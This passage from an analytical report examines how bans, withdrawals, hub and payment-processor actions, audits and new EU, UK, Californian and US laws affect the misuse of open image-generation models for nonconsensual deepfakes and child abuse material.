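On 23 May 2025, Civitai extended the ban from requests to all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media also reported that Civitai had stopped people from earning money from such content a month earlier and had made the content harder to find. These steps did not satisfy its card processor, which cut the site off. According to 404 Media, card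 payments were due to stop on the day Civitai announced the full ban.

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, and the announcement sped up their work. By July, Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the banned models, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Advance notice is fair to uploaders of harmless models, but it also gives people time to copy the harmful ones. A hub could instead hide the models and hear appeals afterwards.

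The 5,000 copies found on Hugging Face don't mean that the ban failed. If Civitai removed at least as many models as Hawkins and colleagues had counted, the copies were at most about 15% of those removed. Others may have survived elsewhere, but they would have been harder to find than they were on Civitai.

Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter than Civitai's had been. They prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without their explicit consent. But enforcement was slow. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

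*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026), the most extensive measurement since the ban, searched eight hubs and found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. This group is much broader than models for abuse, since it includes models for lawful adult content and copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the models were labelled as depicting real people. The study also counted versions and copies separately.

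One of the eight hubs is an archive that lists models from other sites and has no published content rules. Of the 8,318 models found there, 997 (12%) had been removed from Civitai but were still available through the archive. Cui and colleagues report that 63.0% of the models forum users shared through an archive site had been deleted from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded. Forum users probably link to an archive mainly when the original page is gone, which would explain much of the difference.

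Neither percentage measures how often removal works. Both studies started with models in an archive and checked how many had disappeared from their original hub, so they could not include any model that had vanished completely. To measure how well a ban works, researchers would need to list the models before it and then look for each one afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also found that 79% of the restricted models the archive added in April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai announced its first set of new rules. They suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But the archive consists entirely of models from other sites, so a bulk import by a few archivists would produce the same spike. The number of new restricted models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which also suggests copying rather than a mass departure.

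### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer can also withdraw an original model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its official Hugging Face page in late August 2024, after months of criticism over the abuse images in its training data. Users had downloaded it from that page more than six million times in the preceding month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article reports that Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. ZXC172, who uploaded a copy, wrote in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* that Runway had taken the page down.

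Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives. By 7 September, another group had put a copy on Hugging Face under almost the same name. Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025, on its *SD v1.5* page, and 2.36 million in November. Each figure covers about a month, so both are roughly comparable with the earlier six million.

The figures show that the model was still easy to get more than a year after Runway withdrew it. The decline doesn't show that withdrawal reduced use, because old models lose users anyway and many downloads come from software that fetches files automatically. Runway still had a good reason to withdraw the model, since doing so ended its own distribution of a model trained on tainted data.

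Soon after Runway released the model, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as leaked intellectual property, then withdrew the request, as recorded in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread. Removing the model then might have been more effective because far fewer copies would have existed than two years later, although even a few copies are enough for the model to spread again.

### What a developer can do

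A developer has most influence before release. Kamachee and colleagues compared derivatives of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. The developers of the second generation had filtered sexual images out of its training data:

| Base model | Derivatives tagged as explicit | Explicit derivatives per other derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
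| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall in explicit derivatives, from 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x to 186 for 2.x, reflects the general unpopularity of 2.x rather than the direct effect of filtering. The ratios imply that 2.x had about 930 other derivatives, compared with roughly 75,700 for 1.x. The number of explicit derivatives per other derivative fell by about 59%. Filtering may also have made 2.x less popular.

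Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still worthwhile once an unsafe model is in circulation, because requiring extra effort deters some misuse even if it can't prevent all of it. The rapid move to Flux supports this argument, since a safeguard in an attractive new model affects people who would otherwise switch to it. After release, a developer can still send takedown requests for derivatives, as Black Forest Labs does, but the hub decides whether to comply.

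### What a hub can do

A hub can remove a model for all its visitors at once and ban the uploader. It can also check models before publishing them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent for any model of a real person, which would spare victims having to find the models themselves.

Their study includes some evidence that active enforcement works. They found no Civitai models designed for photorealistic depictions of children, and Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. However, Wang and colleagues later searched the eight hubs and placed 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts. The two results may both be right, because Wang and colleagues classified models by their descriptions and didn't limit the category to photorealistic images. Still, the results show that success against one narrow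 type of model doesn't necessarily extend to related ones.

About a quarter of the archived models had files stored on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts. With so few accounts involved, Hugging Face could probably remove a large part of the material without inspecting millions of models. Hubs could also share hashes of the models they remove, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that others can recognise copies. Exact hashes would miss altered files, but much of this archiving seems to be plain copying, since two of the collections contained files with the same 9,982 names.

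### What a hosting service can do

A company that runs models for customers can filter prompts and images no matter which model a customer chooses. These filters matter because modified models rarely include their own. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 included the Stable Diffusion safety filter.

They also found 3,930 of the restricted models in the catalogues of two hosting services, all but two at the same company. Customers could use these models without a graphics card or any technical knowledge. The catalogues don't show what filters the companies applied, so the number doesn't measure what customers could generate.

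A hosting service can also drop a client. OctoML used to run the image generator on Civitai's site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives had said some of the images the company generated "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML ended the relationship after 404 Media's investigation, but Civitai was still selling image generation in 2025.

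On 5 May 2025, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on intimate images. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether the two events reduced activity on three other forums.

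They compared each forum's section for synthetic sexual images with a "synthetic control", a mix of the forum's other pornographic sections weighted to closely match that section's weekly activity before the events. The gap between the two afterwards was an estimate of the events' effect. The three sections averaged 737, 103 and 3,294 more posts a week than their controls. The last gap, for the forum that Cui and colleagues also studied, was the largest among ten sections tested, but with only ten, that could still happen by chance one time in ten.

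Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved rather than stopped. The results are good evidence against a large overall reduction on these forums, but they don't show that the closure caused the increase. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would raise activity in the AI sections and not in the others. The closed site had received fewer than 50,000 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its former users probably couldn't account for an extra 737 posts a week on a single forum. The 23 weeks after the events also included Civitai's ban, so any reduction the ban caused on these forums was smaller than the growth from other sources.

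### What a payment company can do

Payment companies seem to have pushed hubs to change their rules faster than anyone else has. Civitai announced two major restrictions within about a month, and many of its users then moved to a rival, Tensor.Art (404 Media, 2025). In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. When several hubs are under pressure at once, users gain less by moving from one to another.

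The pressure affects the hub's income more than the uploaders'. The "celebrity" models in the Oxford study had received about $1,500 in tips on Civitai in total, or around four cents per model. Some uploaders earn more elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 linked models whose promoters advertised 914 completed commissions, mainly for pornography and copyrighted characters. But most uploaders of celebrity models apparently aren't motivated by money from the hub, so cutting off payments would give them little reason to stop.

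Payment companies also give little public explanation for their decisions, and their rules can remove lawful adult content along with abuse. They can influence only businesses that need them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor, and payment companies cannot put pressure on a volunteer who shares an archive for free.

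## Who may audit, and what the law requires of open release

Rando and colleagues needed no permission to audit Stable Diffusion's filter, because the code and weights were public. Anyone can test an open-weight model in the same way, but auditors can answer only some of their questions from the weights. Some tests are also illegal, and in 2026 the EU, Britain and California changed laws that affect image models.

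### What different audits need

| Question | What the auditor needs | Does a download include it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the released model produce prohibited images? | Outputs | Yes |
| How hard is it to bring back an erased concept? | Weights | Yes |
| How much did the developer's safety training achieve? | Earlier checkpoints | Rarely |
| Did the model train on a particular picture? | Training data | Rarely |
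| How well do a hosted service's filters work? | Access to the service | No |
| How many people misuse the model? | Records of use | No |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a thorough audit needs both the weights and "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Publishers of open weights often withhold most of this information.

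An auditor has to compare a model before and after safety training to measure what the training achieved. Cinder could do this for FLUX.2, but everyone else has only the released version. If Black Forest Labs published the early checkpoints, outsiders could check its figures, but everyone would also get a less safe model. Lending the checkpoints to a few independent auditors under contract would avoid releasing them to the public.

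The operator of a hosted model can keep a record of what people ask for and receive, which helps auditors. Nobody has such a record for a downloaded model, so researchers have to infer misuse from hub downloads and forum posts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to provide access to its AI systems and preserve documents. Officials can copy records during an inspection, and the AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so they may well apply to an image-model publisher's hosted service. They don't give independent researchers a right to the same material.

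The AI Act also requires publishers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and publishers of older ones have until August 2027. A photographer might learn from a summary that a developer scraped a certain website, but not whether a particular photograph was in the final training set.

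### Reporting a flaw in a model that nobody can recall

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the vendor privately and wait before publishing, often for 90 days. The vendor releases a patch, and most users install it. A publisher of model weights can train a safer version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old file.

A short delay is still useful if someone can act on the warning. A hosting service can change its filter, a hub can remove a derivative with a backdoor, and an app developer can switch to a corrected model. Finding everyone who could act on it is difficult, because a weakness in one popular model may also be present in thousands of derivatives. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for passing them to every company affected.

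Once these people have had time to act, researchers have little reason to keep the flaw itself secret. They can publish the failure rate, the model version and the safeguard that failed, and give the working prompts only to people who need to reproduce the result. Rando and colleagues objected to secrecy mainly because it left honest developers unaware of what the filter missed. Publishing these details would address that objection without giving attackers ready-made prompts.

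Legal protection for researchers is patchy. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind private companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing.

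Researchers who test downloaded weights need these commitments less, because they have no account to lose and running a file on their own computer doesn't involve breaking into anyone else's. But the publisher's licence still applies, and if it forbids certain kinds of output, it may also forbid tests that try to produce them. Publishers could easily fix this by adding an exception for good-faith research, though no licence can make a criminal test legal.

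### Testing for child sexual abuse material

In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute CSAM, including material made with AI, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains. Many other countries have similar laws. The British government says it treats synthetic images this way because they often depict real children, including existing victims, and because offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. It also says that large numbers of synthetic images could make it harder for investigators to identify children who need help.

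These reasons apply whatever the maker's motive, so a tester who produced an image to show that a safeguard had failed could face prosecution. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. It has a defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them. That defence might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but it wouldn't protect someone testing a model systematically.

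Testers therefore use substitutes for direct tests. Thiel matched training data against hash lists of known abuse images, and Creţu and colleagues tested a lawful combination, children wearing glasses. A company can also check whether its prompt filter rejects prohibited requests with the image generator switched off. Testers can also check separately for the lawful abilities that a model might combine.

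All these substitutes leave gaps. Hash lists cover only known images, and a test of the prompt filter gives no information about the model behind it. Testing abilities separately works best when the result is negative, because a model that lacks one of them probably can't combine them. When a model has all the abilities, the most important safeguard is training it not to combine them, but the test gives the same result with or without that training.

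Britain has passed a law to allow direct testing. When ministers proposed it in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to check models before release. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) sets out amendments extending the planned defence to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

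The Act lets a minister make regulations that create the defence and set out who may use it, but it does not itself authorise anyone to test. These regulations do not appear to be in place as of early December 2026, so the defence may not yet protect British testers. The scheme would permit testing but not require it, so a publisher could still release a model that no authorised tester had examined.

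The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator optimised for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This extends the law from the images, which were already illegal, to the fine-tuned models. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. In August 2026, the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section for England and Wales as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Once it applies, an auditor who downloads a suspicious derivative to examine it could commit the offence by possessing the file, and so will need the testing defence even without generating an image.

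The EU leaves the question of who may audit to national law. Its new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM has an exception for conduct that national law treats as legitimate under a "without right" defence. The European Parliament and Council give the example of red teaming to check compliance with the ban. The exception does not protect testers in countries without such a defence. The United States appears to have no federal scheme for authorised testers.

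### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-made. Under the Act, a provider is a person or company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A company that builds a picture app on FLUX is therefore normally the app's provider, even though it didn't train the model.

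The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market then had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way to meet the duty. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act*, the code generally calls for more than one layer of marking, and fines for breaking the law can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

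The Act's exemptions for open-source software don't cover this duty, so systems under free and open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50, according to the law firm William Fry. The distinction between a model and a system matters more for publishers of weights. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that Article 50 doesn't cover general-purpose models, although the Commission's guidelines encourage their publishers to build in marking.

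A company that publishes only model weights therefore probably has no marking duty. This is less clear if it also publishes a program that turns a prompt into a picture, because the two together look much like a system. No transition period would apply to models released after 2 August, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein.

The app company can use marking supplied by the model's publisher, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the company must still show that the marking works. If it fine-tunes the model, it would be wise to test the marking again, since training can weaken a mark in the weights. Mistral says it made its marks optional in its API because customers have their own marking arrangements.

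The code's first draft went further on open-weight models. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the draft suggested building marks into their weights during training to help later users comply.

Article 50 separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Private individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, so the Act doesn't require them to mark the pictures they make.

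### The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned certain systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It prohibits selling or supplying such a system if producing these images is its intended purpose, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

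The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and usage restrictions among possible safeguards. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing them. Providers must also correct reported misuse, using measures that are reasonable for the way they distribute the system, "such as open-source releases". The lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases, although someone who publishes only a model's weights could again argue that a model is not a system.

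How strict the ban is for open models will depend largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting a safety filter can take one line of code, which would be hard to call significant, so a publisher with no other safeguard would be in a weak legal position if its model readily produced these images. Collecting pictures and fine-tuning the model on them looks much more like a significant modification. Loading someone else's LoRA is a harder case, because making it took technical work but using it takes a few clicks. The rule is only days old, and neither the AI Office nor the courts have settled the question.

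Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited images. Using a poorly protected model to make landscapes does not break it, and neither does producing an intimate image by accident. Private users are probably outside this ban, but criminal law may apply to them. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing intimate deepfakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

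### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September 2026 the state removed this threshold, with immediate effect, through an amendment reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026). The law now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. This seems to include publishers of open weights, and perhaps hobbyists who publish a complete derivative model.

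These providers must put a hidden disclosure in every picture, to the extent technically feasible. It must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. Providers must offer a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct users to a suitable third-party tool. They may limit access to the tool to prevent misuse, which leaves some room for measures against forgery.

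These requirements fit a hosted service much better than a downloaded model. A fixed message trained into the weights can't contain each picture's date or a unique identifier. Code around the model can add both, but users can delete that code. A court could read the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" as excusing publishers of weights from most of the duty, or as requiring at least a default mark in the official code.

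A provider who licenses a system must tell the licensee about the law. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. Providers don't have to monitor licensees, so this procedure is unlikely to affect people who download a model anonymously.

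From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* prohibits hosting platforms from "knowingly" making available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. The definition of a hosting platform expressly covers sites that offer model weights for download.

This could be the law's largest effect on open image models, because hubs hold many older models and derivatives that nobody designed to add such disclosures. A strict reading would require a hub to remove any such models it knows about. But if marking bare weights isn't technically feasible, a model without disclosures may comply, and the hub could keep it. It is also unclear whether a LoRA counts as a system, since it can't make a picture without a base model.

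The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day a provider is in violation counts separately, so 30 days would cost $150,000. The daily rule doesn't mention model hubs. Only public authorities can sue (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), so a person whose likeness appears in an unmarked deepfake can't use this law to claim damages.

### The Take It Down Act

The US federal Take It Down Act covers images, not the models that make them. Since May 2025, it has made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. For images of adults, publication is a crime only if it was intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three years for images of children.

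Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host material from users have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

The Act probably requires a hub such as Civitai, where users post pictures, to remove a reported image. It doesn't require the hub to remove the LoRA that produced the image, even if the LoRA has no other purpose. It also generally doesn't punish someone who makes an intimate deepfake of an adult but doesn't show it to anyone.

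The laws therefore bind different people:

| Law | Publisher of weights | Hub | Business that offers the model to others | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Only if the release counts as a system | No, unless it also runs models | Yes | No |
| EU ban on intimate-deepfake systems | Only if the release counts as a system | Probably not, unless it also runs models | Yes | Probably not, but criminal law may apply |
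| California AI Transparency Act | Apparently, where technically feasible | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, as a provider or licensee | Only as an identifiable licensee |
| Take It Down Act | No | Must remove reported images, if it mainly hosts users' material | The same, if it mainly hosts users' material | Must not publish the images |

### The dispute over open release

None of these laws bans the release of weights as such, and people still disagree about whether publishers should release them. Supporters argue that open weights allow repeatable research and scrutiny the publisher doesn't control. A company that chooses who may audit its model can deny access to its critics.

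The other main argument is about competition. Black Forest Labs argues that open models let developers, from "kitchen table startups" to large companies, build new tools. It reports that its founders have contributed to three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total. A small company can adapt such a model without paying to train its own or depending on a larger rival's prices. The number of downloads shows how widely people use these models, but not how many of the projects built with them a hosted service could have supported equally well.

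Opponents reply that a publisher can't recall the weights and that users can undo the safeguards. The abuse is also well documented. In one case from the UK government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a page linking to optimised models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

Release is irreversible, and a company that waits can still publish later, so there is a good argument for waiting when important tests are unfinished. But independent researchers can't examine the weights in the meantime. A staged release to outside researchers would reduce this problem, provided that the publisher doesn't choose only friendly ones and gives them enough time.

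### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. An assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
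2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive pictures a month with existing tools. After a new model is released, they make 500 with it and 700 with the older tools. Counting all 500 would overstate the effect of the release, because 300 replaced pictures people would have made anyway. The marginal increase is 200. In practice, the hard part is estimating what would have happened without the release.

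Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for intimate deepfakes, which also seemed hard to defend against. Although the framework is often cited in favour of openness, its assessment of deepfakes is one of the clearest warnings about open image models.

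In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence at the time was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The report is weaker guidance for image models than for large language models, because the executive order behind it concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion had only about one billion.

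The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large group of experts for governments, described broad agreement that openness should be assessed by its marginal risk. A serious difficulty remains, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds 10% to the existing risk, each step looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high. A regulator should therefore also track total harm against a fixed starting point.

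The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret the tests of FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test rival open models to assess the marginal risk of its own release. If people who want to make abusive pictures would otherwise use one of those rivals, a model that refuses more often adds little risk and might even reduce it. But a better model may attract new users or make abusive pictures more convincing, and a comparison of violation rates would not measure either effect.

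Kamachee and colleagues' case for safeguards is compatible with assessing releases by their marginal risk. Even if an unsafe model is already available, a publisher can choose whether to add safeguards to a new one. Adding them may make a large difference even when the decision to release the model makes only a small one.

The EU's new ban partly avoids the problem of a rising baseline, because it requires regulators to compare a provider's safeguards with the state of the art. As safeguards improve, providers will have to do more, however many unsafe models are in circulation. To apply that standard, regulators will need to know how well the best current safeguards work, including after users modify the model. Publishers have released few absolute failure rates, so the AI Office may have to use its powers to obtain them.
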